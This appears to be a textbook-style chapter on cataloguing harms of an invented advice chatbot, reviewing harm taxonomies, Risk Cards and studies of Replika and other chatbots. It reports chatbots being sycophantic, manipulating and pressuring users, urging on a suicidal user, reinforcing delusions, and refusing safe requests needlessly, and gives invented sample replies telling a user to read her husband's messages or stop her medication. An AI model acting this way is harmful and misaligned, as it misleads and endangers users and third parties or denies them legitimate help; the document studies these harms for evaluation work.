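Most evaluation work is on capability. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few on human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was thin even on a popular subject, how systems represent groups of people. Of the 83 evaluations they counted on this subject, 17% were about gender and occupation, and they found gaps for age, religion, disability and social class.

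The survey is three years old, and researchers have since paid more attention to users. But many newer studies, such as the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues, use simulated users, so strictly speaking they show what chatbots do, not what happens to real users.

The scheme has no separate layer for the organisation that runs the product, although that organisation writes the system prompt and decides when to launch. An analyst whose work will inform a decision should therefore note who could act on each finding. For the invented chatbot, the analyst could reasonably study the first two layers and rely on other people's research for the third, because one company would struggle to measure antibiotic resistance.

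### Where candidate harms come from

Complaints are the easiest source of harms for the list, because a company already has them in its support messages and app-store reviews. However, they come only from people who noticed that something was wrong. A woman who left a good husband because of a chatbot's one-sided advice may never blame the chatbot, and her husband cannot complain about a conversation he does not know about. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database add cases from other companies' products, but mostly cases that somebody thought were worth reporting.

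Workshops can bring in people who would not complain or make the news. Derczynski and colleagues argue that members of a group know best which stereotypes hurt them and how. For the invented chatbot, the analyst might invite a pharmacist, a couples counsellor and some people who have left controlling partners. A dozen people are too few to show how common a harm is, but they may well describe one the engineers had not thought of.

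Structured ethical reflection can suggest harms that nobody has yet experienced. In one version, a group considers a product from four ethical perspectives in turn. Suppose the invented chatbot remembers that a user once complained about her husband's drinking. Consequentialism is about results, so the group asks whether the memory leads to better advice or prolongs an old grievance. Duty ethics is about rights and obligations, and the husband never agreed to let a company keep a note about his drinking. Relational ethics is about how people treat one another and who has power over whom, so the group considers whether the wife might take every quarrel to the app instead of to him. Virtue ethics is about character, so the group asks whether a year of using the chatbot would make her more or less patient in an argument.

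The group can ask the same questions about the company and society as well as the individual user. Project teams already tend to argue from results and rules, so the relational and virtue perspectives are more likely to produce something new. It helps to settle on a handful of issues and then discuss them with people outside the project. The method produces good questions but no evidence that any of these harms happens.

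Stahl and Eke (2023), in *The ethics of ChatGPT*, tried to make ethical reflection more systematic. They merged the checklists from three established methods for studying new technologies with a list of AI issues published by the European Parliament, which gave 93 partly overlapping issues. For each issue, they wrote a short argument about how ChatGPT might affect it, for better and for worse. They scored the likelihood and severity of each effect from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores.

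Thirty concerns, including safety, autonomy, bias and responsibility, received the highest possible score of 9. Eleven benefits, including health and the labour market, also scored 9. Scoring the benefits is a strength, because most lists leave them out.

The scores are much weaker than the arguments behind them. Multiplying two scores from 1 to 3 can only give 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9, and nearly a third of the issues tie for first place, so the results don't show which to study first. An unlikely disaster (1 × 3) also gets the same score as a common nuisance (3 × 1). Stahl and Eke acknowledge that the scores are their own interpretations, and they published the full spreadsheet so that others could disagree.

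### A Risk Card for the invented chatbot

Once an analyst has a candidate harm, a Risk Card is a good way to define it precisely. Derczynski and colleagues designed this one-page form to describe a single risk in enough detail for someone to test for it. The card below is for the invented chatbot, and its sample exchange is also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Confirming an unfounded suspicion about a partner |
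| Description | The chatbot treats a user's guess that a partner is unfaithful or dishonest as a fact, having heard only one side. Anxious or jealous users are most at risk, along with their partners. |
| Place in a taxonomy | Leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) |
| Who could suffer which harm | User: distress, a needless break-up. Partner: false accusation, loss of privacy, possibly violence. Company: legal claims, loss of reputation. |
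| Evidence | Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships, but did not measure harm. |
| What has to happen for harm to occur | The user believes the reply and acts on it, for instance by searching the partner's phone. |
| Sample prompt and reply | A user writes that her husband has come home late twice this week and asks if he is having an affair. The chatbot replies that this is a classic sign and suggests checking his messages. |
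| Notes | The chatbot may resist at first and give in after many turns. Memory may carry the suspicion into later conversations. |

The field on what has to happen is the most useful here because it separates the bad reply from the harm. It shows that an analyst who reads only the replies will not learn whether anyone searched a phone. The field on who could suffer harm includes the husband, whom a list of bad replies could easily leave out.

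A card has no field for likelihood or severity, so it doesn't show how big the risk is. Derczynski and colleagues want assessors to use the sample prompt only as a starting point, try many variations by hand, and record every prompt they try, including those that cause no trouble.

### How the published lists differ

An analyst does not have to write every card from scratch, because researchers have already published dozens of taxonomies of harms, which they developed in quite different ways.

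Weidinger and colleagues compiled their 2021 taxonomy from research in several fields, reports by civil-society groups, the news and their own experience. It lists 21 risks in six areas and labels each one "observed" or "anticipated". They finished it in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They left out harms from training, risks from much more capable future systems, and risks that depend on a specific application. Someone analysing an advice chatbot will therefore need to add the risks specific to that use.

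Hagendorff worked from the bottom up, reading the documents in the review paragraph by paragraph and creating a new code for each ethical argument that no existing code covered. This produced 378 issues, which Hagendorff then grouped into 19 topics.

In *Ethical Issues in Large Language Models*, Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen (2024) started with an existing framework, the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include transparency and human oversight. They took 434 mentions of ethical issues from 116 papers, reduced them to 39 categories, and placed these under the seven requirements. One of the three researchers did the sorting, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have sorted the issues the same way.

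The largest collection, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), takes 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The second is by type of harm, divided into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The collection keeps growing, and the December 2025 version alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The repository covers AI in general, so it includes subjects such as arms races between developers.

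*LLM Harms* (2025) sorts harms into five categories: harms before deployment, harms in the model's direct output, misuse, harms to society, and harms in applications such as education or high-stakes decisions. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal about who should answer for harms, uses the same five categories but describes them as stages in a model's life. This description is only partly accurate, since misuse is defined by someone's intention and harm to society by its scale.

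The totals are not comparable, and a longer list does not necessarily cover more harms. Laakso and colleagues count an issue again each time another paper raises it, and many of the 1,725 entries in the repository overlap, whereas the 21 risks from 2021 are all different.

The following table shows where the case from the Risk Card falls under each scheme. In that case, the chatbot supports a wife's suspicion and suggests reading her husband's messages. Some placements are debatable.

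| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Where the case would go |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Content | Misinformation, or human-computer interaction |
| Hagendorff | Topic of debate | Interaction risks |
| Laakso and colleagues | Ethical principle | Human agency and oversight, under "echo chambers" |
| Slattery and colleagues, first sorting | Cause | AI system, unintentional, after release |
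| Slattery and colleagues, second sorting | Type of harm | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| *LLM Harms* | Stage | Direct output |
| Derczynski and colleagues | Victim and type of harm | User and husband, harm between people |

Each way of sorting suits a different job. People who read conversations need categories based on content, because that is what they can see. Engineers need categories based on cause to find a fix, and workshop organizers need categories based on who is harmed to decide whom to invite. For the invented chatbot, the analyst could label each conversation by content and add a second label for the person at risk. If a single list mixes the two, raters have to choose between, say, "misinformation" and "harm to a partner" even when both are true.

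### When lists follow the literature

One objection to all these lists is that they show what researchers write about, which may differ a lot from what happens to users. The review by Laakso and colleagues supports this objection. Of its 116 papers, 65 discuss biased data or outputs and 27 discuss academic integrity and the tracking of sources. Only four discuss dangerous content such as unsafe advice, and three discuss echo chambers, the review's term for models' tendency to agree with users instead of challenging them. The review's literature search took place in June 2023, and less than two years later OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because it agreed with users in this way.

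Academics naturally write about problems in universities. The search terms also affected which harms appeared, since they included words for fairness and discrimination but left out words for safety, which had brought up too many irrelevant papers. Few of the papers were empirical, including only three of those on cheating and lost learning, one of the most popular subjects.

Hagendorff also criticises citation chains, in which each paper repeats a claim from an earlier one until the risk looks well established. One example is the claim that language models help people create pathogens, which Hagendorff traced to a few experiments too weak to support it. That judgement was about early models, and today's are far more capable. An unsupported claim may still be true, or become true later, so weak evidence is a reason to test a risk rather than remove it from the list.

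Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them draw on the same earlier work. Six of the repository's seven domains closely match the six areas of the 2021 taxonomy. A later version of that taxonomy is one of the 116 papers in the Finnish review, and Hagendorff cites it throughout.

The lists are still useful for reminding an analyst of harms that a small team would forget. However, how often a harm appears in the literature is not a measure of how much it matters. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, which Slattery and colleagues list among its limitations.

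### Choosing a list and testing it

A sensible way to start is to cut down one broad list of harms, recording the reason for each cut. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of prompts for testing models' safeguards, keeps five of the six areas from the 2021 taxonomy and drops the one on automation, access and the environment. The cut makes sense here because testers cannot measure a data centre's electricity use from a model's reply to a single prompt.

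Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers only 8 of their 24 subdomains, and the narrowest covers one. That is a good reason to start with all 24, even if most turn out to be irrelevant. The analyst of the invented chatbot could remove competition between developers and failures of government, which would not show up in any conversation, and pass cyberattacks to a red team. Perhaps eight subdomains would remain. The analyst might then add a ninth category for replies that confirm a user's unfounded belief, since none of the 24 specifically covers that.

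Keeping all 24 categories would add many hours of rating. If a rater needs one minute per category for each conversation, 1,000 conversations take 400 hours with 24 categories and 150 hours with nine. A longer list also produces more false alarms. If raters wrongly see a given harm in 1% of harmless conversations, and their errors in different categories are independent, they would flag about 21% of harmless conversations at least once with 24 categories (1 − 0.99^24), compared with about 9% with nine.

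The shorter list may have lost something important, so the analyst should test its coverage on real incidents. Suppose the company collects 200 incidents from complaints, news reports and incident databases, leaving out any that it used to write the list. Two people sort them independently and set aside every incident that fits no category. If 14 are left over, the list misses 7% of such incidents, with a plausible range of about 4% to 11%. The percentage matters less than what the 14 have in common. If nine involve users who stopped seeing their friends, the list needs a category for that, but if all 14 are different, an "other" category will probably do.

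Leaving out incidents already used is important. Slattery and colleagues placed 87% of their 1,725 entries in the 24 subdomains, and the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. But they had revised their categories until the entries fitted, so the figure does not measure how well the categories would fit new cases.

A list can also pass because its categories are too broad. A category like "harmful content" would cover almost any incident, so none would be left over. The analyst should therefore check how often the two people chose the same category, and split or rewrite the categories where they often disagreed. The repository has not yet been tested this way with outside users.

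Some categories may have no recorded incidents. The harm could be rare, its victims could be unaware of it, as with the husband whose wife reads his messages, or it could be one that nobody has suffered yet. The 2021 label "anticipated" lets the analyst keep a severe harm on the list without claiming that it has already happened.

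## The categories of harm and how each shows in a conversation

Each category of harm needs a definition and a sign that readers can point to in the conversation, so that two readers usually agree on whether it applies.

| Category | Who is harmed | Sign in the conversation | Test that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and unequal service | Members of the group | A stereotype, or a worse answer than other users get | The same message with only the user's group or language changed |
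| False information and bad advice | The user and anyone in the user's care | A statement that a reliable source contradicts | Questions with known answers |
| Loss of privacy | The user and people the user mentions | A personal detail that the request did not call for | A made-up secret planted in one conversation and looked for in others |
| Help with wrongdoing | The victim of the act | Usable help with an illegal or cruel plan | Red-teaming |
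| Abusive content | The user | Insults, threats, or sexual remarks after the user objects | Small talk and role play with simulated users who say stop |
| Sycophancy | The user and the other party to a dispute | Support for whoever is telling the story | The same dispute told from each side |
| Emotional dependence | The user, friends and family | The user drops other people for the chatbot, or the chatbot encourages it | Following the same users for weeks |
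| False displays of empathy | Lonely or distressed users | A claim to have feelings, or stock sympathy with no fitting help | Ratings of whole conversations in which distress grows |
| Reinforcement of delusions | The user and people the delusion concerns | A reply that treats the belief as true or adds to it | Clinicians' ratings of replies to delusional and ordinary messages |
| Failure in a crisis | The user or others in danger | Missed danger, or no route to human help | Questions graded by risk, each sent many times |
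| Manipulation | The user | Guilt, deceit or pressure to stay or pay | Simulated users who try to leave or refuse to buy |
| Needless refusal and paternalism | People with a good reason to ask | No useful answer to a safe request | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Effects beyond the conversation | Workers, the public, people near data centres | Usually none | Surveys, job figures, electricity and water records |

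### What Replika users posted

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its list of harms on conversations, whereas most published lists start from research papers. The study covers Replika, an app in which users create an artificial friend or partner, and draws on 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour in six categories. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

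| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10%, physical aggression 8% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | One kind only |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinion 3% |
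| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | One kind only |

Relational transgression means breaking the rules that people expect others to follow in a close relationship. General lists of harms tend to leave it out. When one user wrote that her daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and asked about work. Zhang and colleagues class this reply as disregard. Another user, plainly hurt, wrote that their Replika had cheated after it described sex with others, although software cannot really be unfaithful.

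The percentages are shares of the harmful excerpts, so they don't show how often Replika did any of these things. People also tend to post the exchanges that shock or amuse them. In one popular game on the forum, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, which must have raised the figure for antisocial behaviour. GPT-4o probably also flagged too many excerpts as harmful. The two researchers found harm in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they read (23%), but the share in the whole collection was 29%, and that gap is too large to be chance.

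Zhang and colleagues also sort the cases by the chatbot's role, which depends on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages it or lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator: it calls the user a failure | Instigator: it brings up smoking and calls it cool |
| User starts it | Facilitator: it offers to help a user who wants to drink too much | Enabler: it is "fine with" a user hitting a brother with a belt |

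The role names come from human wrongdoing and sound as if the software had intentions, but the distinction is useful for choosing tests. When a test consists of harmful requests, the user always starts, so the test can reveal facilitators and enablers but will miss the other two roles. Sexual misconduct was the largest kind of harm in the collection apart from false information, and many of the complaints about it concerned unsolicited advances, which a tester would find only by chatting about something else.

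### Harms that can show in a single reply

#### Discrimination and unequal service

Discrimination means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. It can be open, as when Replika equated being gay with being perverted. It can also be worse service, which nobody can see in a single conversation. If the invented advice chatbot tells an English speaker with chest pain to call an ambulance and a Spanish speaker to rest and drink water, the analyst has to compare the two replies to notice the difference.

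Models can also be more sycophantic towards some users than others. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites earlier tests in which sycophancy varied between Arabic and English and was particularly high when the user appeared to be Hispanic. The study itself compares the apps and websites the public uses with the developer interface, through which programmers and researchers reach the bare model.

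One study sent accounts of personal quarrels to four chatbots, through both the app and the developer interface, and looked for four signs of sycophancy. With the signs pooled, the rate for ChatGPT was 82% in the app and 64% through the developer interface. The rates were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app, at 61%, than through the developer interface, at 68%. Ordinary users of three of the four products therefore got less frank advice than programmers did. The difference also matters for research methods, because 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a review the paper cites relied mainly on the developer interface.

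#### False information and bad advice

Bad advice is a recommendation that a competent adviser would not give. Unlike false information, it may contain no factual errors. For example, a chatbot gives bad advice if it correctly tells a diabetic the benefits of fasting and then recommends a three-day fast.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested five models released in 2024 on 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Error rates rose when the question came with a mistaken belief, such as asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Real users often include what they already think, so a test that leaves out such beliefs probably underestimates the error rate.

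#### Loss of privacy

Loss of privacy means that someone loses control over who knows what about them. Someone reading conversations can see a chatbot ask for an address it does not need, or bring up a user's miscarriage when she asks for a recipe. Finding out what the company does with the data requires an audit, because the conversations do not show it.

The Replika collection has 424 excerpts in this category. In some, the chatbot seemed to know a nickname or a choice of clothes that the user had never mentioned, and users felt watched. A lucky guess would have the same effect, so the excerpts are weak evidence of spying, though they are good evidence that users were distressed. An analyst can get clearer evidence by planting a made-up secret. If the analyst tells the invented chatbot about a fictitious debt on Monday and the debt appears in a letter to an employer on Thursday, the memory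 feature has a fault that the company can fix.

#### Help with wrongdoing, and abusive content

When a chatbot helps with wrongdoing, the victim is usually someone outside the conversation. Ghosh and colleagues, in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that people no longer need technical skill to do such harm because they can ask for it in plain language. One of their examples is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which in early 2026 would, on request, edit other users' photographs to undress the people in them. A woman in such a photograph took no part in the conversation and may not have known about it.

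For text, the analyst should ask how much the reply adds to what the user could already do. Instructions for getting past a phone's lock add to it, but a general remark that jealous partners sometimes read each other's messages does not.

Abusive content targets the user. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 excerpts with sexual misconduct and 658 with verbal abuse, such as telling users they were worthless. The same sexual remark can be welcome in one conversation and harassment in another, so the signs of harassment are that the chatbot continued after the user objected, or that it had information showing the user was a child.

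### Interaction harms

#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. Klem and Peters identify four signs of it. The model may approve of what the user did, soften deserved criticism, accept a slanted account of events, or take the user's side, whatever it is.

Their cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. To test for side-taking, they wrote each of 1,000 quarrels up in two versions, one from each party's point of view, and counted the chatbot as sycophantic if it told both parties they were not in the wrong. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks if she was wrong to go. To test for the remaining signs, they used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had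 judged to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o judge the chatbot's replies.

ChatGPT took both sides of a quarrel more often in the app than through the developer interface, by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek did so less often in the app, in 43% of quarrels compared with 82% through the developer interface. One result does not predict the other, which is a further reason to test the product as well as the bare model.

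Side-taking is the most convincing of the four signs because the chatbot contradicts itself. But the researchers allowed only a verdict of guilty or not guilty, with no explanation, so a chatbot that found little fault with either party would clear both and count as sycophantic. The other signs are harder to interpret, since softened criticism may be ordinary tact. They are also less stable. When Klem and Peters sent the same post to an app three times, the three replies got the same mark on a given sign only 76% of the time.

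Results also depend on how the test is worded and how sycophancy is defined. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how models respond to social cues, warns that a single neutral prompt may underestimate the risk, because real users express confidence or distress or ask for approval. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that mainly counts agreement about facts, but the least sycophantic on the one that Klem and Peters adapted. A finding that a chatbot "is sycophantic" is therefore of little use without the specific sign of sycophancy that was measured.

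#### Emotional dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort so heavily that their other relationships or daily life suffer. Signs can appear in the user's messages, such as cancelled plans or panic when the service is down, and in the chatbot's replies. For example, when a user asked Replika whether to leave work early, it answered yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Zhang and colleagues class this reply as control, a category that covers 639 of their excerpts.

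Products other than apps like Replika are also at risk. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a workshop at Stanford that Anthropic co-organised, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". A user of the invented advice chatbot who returns every night to talk about her divorce may come to treat it as a friend, whatever its makers intended.

It is hard to tell from the conversations whether that hurts her. The report lists benefits, including less loneliness and a safe place to practise social skills, but reaches no conclusion about the net effect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how talking to a companion could relieve loneliness at the time but increase it overall by drawing the user away from people. It also cites an argument that the effect depends largely on whether the chatbot complements human company or replaces it.

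Ghosh and colleagues call reliance on chatbots as substitutes for people dangerous. They point to two 2025 studies in which people with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and in which heavier use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. This could be because such use harms people, or because unhappy people turn to chatbots for companionship more. An analyst can therefore count signs of dependence in transcripts, but showing harm requires following users over time or running an experiment.

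#### False displays of empathy

A display of empathy is false when it leads the user to believe in feelings or understanding that the software does not have, or when it replaces help. A chatbot that writes "I know exactly how you feel" to a widow makes a false claim about itself. If it instead writes "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then pastes a general paragraph about grief, it avoids the false claim but still doesn't help her.

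Deng, Zhang and colleagues studied the second problem, which they call superficial empathy, in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026). They built simulated users from 298 conversations, most about wrongdoing or moral dilemmas, and had these users talk to five models. In half of the 2,980 resulting dialogues, the simulated user became steadily more emotional. In one example, the chatbot expresses sympathy for a user who has been stealing, then immediately adds that stealing is never okay, without asking what happened.

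Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the dialogues for superficial empathy and several other failures. It found at least one failure in 64% of GPT-4o's dialogues without rising emotion and in 77% of those with it. The increase is more informative than the level because the judge seems to have applied a very strict standard. Across the five models, it found a failure in 84% of the dialogues on harmless topics even without rising emotion. Three people checked 100 of its labels and found 92% of them appropriate by majority vote, but they agreed with each other only a little more than expected by chance. The five models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

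#### Reinforcement of delusions

A delusion is a firm belief that has no basis in evidence and persists despite evidence against it. A chatbot reinforces a delusion by treating it as true or adding detail to it. Someone reading transcripts cannot diagnose the user, so the label for this harm should cover any reply that supports an unfounded belief.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that showed symptoms such as suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length. They sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

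Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that with the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones. With GPT-5, the paid version, they were nine times as high. The failure rates behind these odds ratios depend on how often the ordinary messages drew a poor reply. If that happened 2% of the time, for instance, the psychotic messages would have drawn poor replies about 47% of the time with the free version and about 16% with GPT-5.

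The difference between versions is also a case of unequal service. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the press release for the published study, notes that people at risk of psychosis may be over-represented among the poor, who are less likely to pay. It adds that the confidence intervals for the three versions overlap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

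Each reply in that study answered a single message, but delusions often grow over weeks. The news site 404 Media reports on a test that used conversations of up to 116 turns about the belief that the world is a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Results for this harm are therefore likely to become outdated quickly.

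Shen and colleagues list several parts of a good reply: recognising the psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging urgency and offering resources. If the invented chatbot gives a helpline number to a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him, but also advises him to gather proof, it has offered a resource and reinforced the psychosis. Marking each part separately would show the company which ones to fix.

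#### Failure in a crisis

A crisis is a situation in which the user or someone else may soon come to serious harm. The chatbot fails if it misses the danger, makes it worse or doesn't direct the user to human help. The worst replies in the Replika collection showed no sign that the program had detected the subject. For example, when one user revealed a plan to die the next day, Replika told the user to do it mindfully.

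PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a larger test. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of risk. They sent each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and coded all 9,000 responses as direct answers or as deflections and refusals. When a chatbot deflected or refused, they also recorded whether it suggested seeking help.

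The chatbots behaved consistently at the lowest and highest levels of risk, but varied in between. According to Value The Markets' *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*, ChatGPT consistently answered some questions about how deadly particular methods are. Ryan McBain, one of the researchers, said it should have treated those questions as a warning sign. The researchers did not rate the quality of the answers, so a direct answer in their data is not always a bad one. They also sent every question without context. In the invented chatbot, the same question might come after the user has talked for an hour about losing a job, and a good reply would take that conversation into account.

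#### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through guilt or deceit. Zhang and colleagues separate it from control, in which the pressure is open. When one user told Replika that there were not enough coins left for a necklace, it asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try. In other excerpts, it expressed jealousy when users talked about human friends.

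Not all persuasion is manipulation. A chatbot that urges a smoker to quit and gives accurate reasons is trying to change his behaviour, but it leaves him able to weigh those reasons. Asking who gains, and whether the pressure would still work if the user understood it, helps to tell the two apart. The necklace request benefits someone other than the user, and it would not work if the user understood it.

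Automated judges are weak at spotting this. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 Replika conversations, using eight of the behaviours in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy and a label for no harm. The best model, GPT-4o, chose the right label 86% of the time and the worst 26%. Even strong models were poor at identifying manipulation, and they often flagged harmless conversations. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the human annotator saw the models' predictions before finalising the labels. For the invented chatbot, people should read the conversations in which users try to leave or cancel, because the company has most to gain from pressuring users then.

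### Needless refusal and paternalism

A refusal is needless when the chatbot could have answered safely. Paternalism is overriding an adult's choice for the adult's own good, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss the risks of a legal but dangerous sport with someone who has already decided to take it up. Both count as harms because they hurt the people who ask, such as a nurse who cannot find out the right dose of a drug or a bereaved father who cannot get a plain answer about suicide.

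In the test with 9,000 responses, for example, Gemini was the least likely of the three chatbots to answer any question about suicide, including ones about basic medical statistics. McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard" with its safeguards. A company that counted only dangerous answers would have scored Gemini best.

Repeated refusals also do harm. Deng and colleagues describe refusal looping, in which a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word while the user keeps explaining. In their example, the user asks why a theft matters if the shop is insured. A chatbot could answer that question well without helping anyone steal. An analyst who counts only first replies would record one cautious refusal and miss the repeated refusals that follow.

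Where protection becomes paternalism is a question of values that more data will not settle. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed on how far companies should restrict erotic role play between adults and AI companions, and on how much emotional intimacy a companion should allow. The analyst can report how often the chatbot refuses adults' lawful requests, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

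### How reducing one harm can increase another

Companies often try to make chatbots kinder, but this may make them least reliable with the people who most need them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy by training five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

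The training itself did not cause the problem. The researchers trained three of the models in the same way to give cold, concise replies, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused about as many harmful requests, so a company that ran only those tests would have seen no problem. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle warmth better, but the experiment shows that a company has to check whether they do.

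Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern. One of their models, a version of Llama 3 with extra training in emotional support, scored higher than the ordinary version for empathy (6.8 against 6.5 out of 10) but lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6). These differences are small, and a language model gave the scores, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment on warmth.

Stricter safeguards have a similar drawback. Suppose 200 of the hypothetical chatbot's 100,000 daily conversations about health and relationships come from people in a crisis, and a filter replaces the chatbot's reply with a helpline number when it detects a crisis. At its normal setting, the filter catches 90% of the crises and wrongly interrupts 2% of the other conversations. A stricter setting raises those rates to 99% and 6%.

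| Setting | Crises caught | Crises missed | Others interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | 20 | 1,996 |
| Strict | 198 | 2 | 5,988 |

The strict setting catches 18 more crises a day and interrupts 3,992 more people who were in no danger, or about 220 for each extra crisis. That may still be worth it if the alternative is a death. But some of the people it interrupts will learn to hide their distress or go to a chatbot with no safeguards, and the table doesn't include these effects. The company could get most of the benefit with less harm by showing the helpline number above a normal, careful answer.

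A company that changes its chatbot to reduce one harm should measure the other harms most likely to increase as a result. It should check for false information and sycophancy after making the chatbot warmer, and for needless refusals after making its filters stricter.

### Effects beyond the conversation

Some harms come from millions of people using chatbots and would not appear in any transcript. Ghosh and colleagues compare nine types of harm across five types of system to see which harms are specific to chatbots. In their table, "general AI" means automated systems of every kind, "other chatbots" includes old ones that follow written rules, and "task-specific AI" includes programs that predict protein shapes.

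| Type of harm | General AI | Language models | Other chatbots | Chatbots built on language models | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| False information | Partial | Strong | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Loss of autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
| Harm to relationships | Little | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
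| Deepfakes and fake nudes | Little | Strong | Little | Strong | Little |
| Harm to workers | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Concentration of power | Strong | Partial | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Environmental damage | Strong | Strong | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Answers that users cannot check or contest | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |

Chatbots built on language models are the only systems in the table strongly linked to all nine harms. No other system is strongly linked to the harms to autonomy and relationships, which supports giving interaction harms the most attention. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, made in a paper that argues against chatbots, and they don't measure how large each harm is. The table also leaves out benefits.

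On work, Ghosh and colleagues report that freelance hiring for writing and visual work fell after ChatGPT came out, and they worry that chatbots will take over the simple tasks through which beginners learn a trade, such as first drafts and summaries. On public information, they cite a study in which models from several companies all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor about time. A single user would notice nothing odd, but public discussion narrows if millions of people get the same two ideas.

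On environmental harm, Carnegie Mellon University projected in 2025 that data centre growth could raise American electricity bills by 8% on average by 2030, and by as much as 25% in some regions. Data centres do much besides running chatbots, so chatbots would cause only part of any increase. The company behind the invented chatbot could record its own electricity and water use and report them separately, since dividing them among conversations would give a tiny number for each and hide the total.

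### Recording an exchange that fits three categories

Suppose a woman tells the invented chatbot that her husband has been swapping her blood-pressure tablets for something else, so she has stopped taking them. Her only evidence is that the new ones are a slightly different colour. The chatbot replies that her instincts are right, that a few weeks without the tablets will do no harm, and that she should confide in it instead of her sister.

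This invented exchange falls under reinforcement of delusions, bad advice and emotional dependence. If the analyst enters it once in each category and adds up the categories, the same conversation is counted three times. Each conversation should instead have one row, with a tick for every category that applies and a note of the sentence that supports each tick. Here, a different part of the reply supports each of the three ticks. When the same words support two labels, the analyst should use the narrower one, so the remark about her instincts is ticked as reinforcing a delusion and not also as sycophancy.

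Deng and colleagues recorded their dialogues in much this way. Their judge first decided whether a dialogue contained any failure, then marked which categories applied. Klem and Peters had to keep a similar distinction because each of their 19,000 open-ended replies received three judgements, one for each sign, making 57,000 in total.

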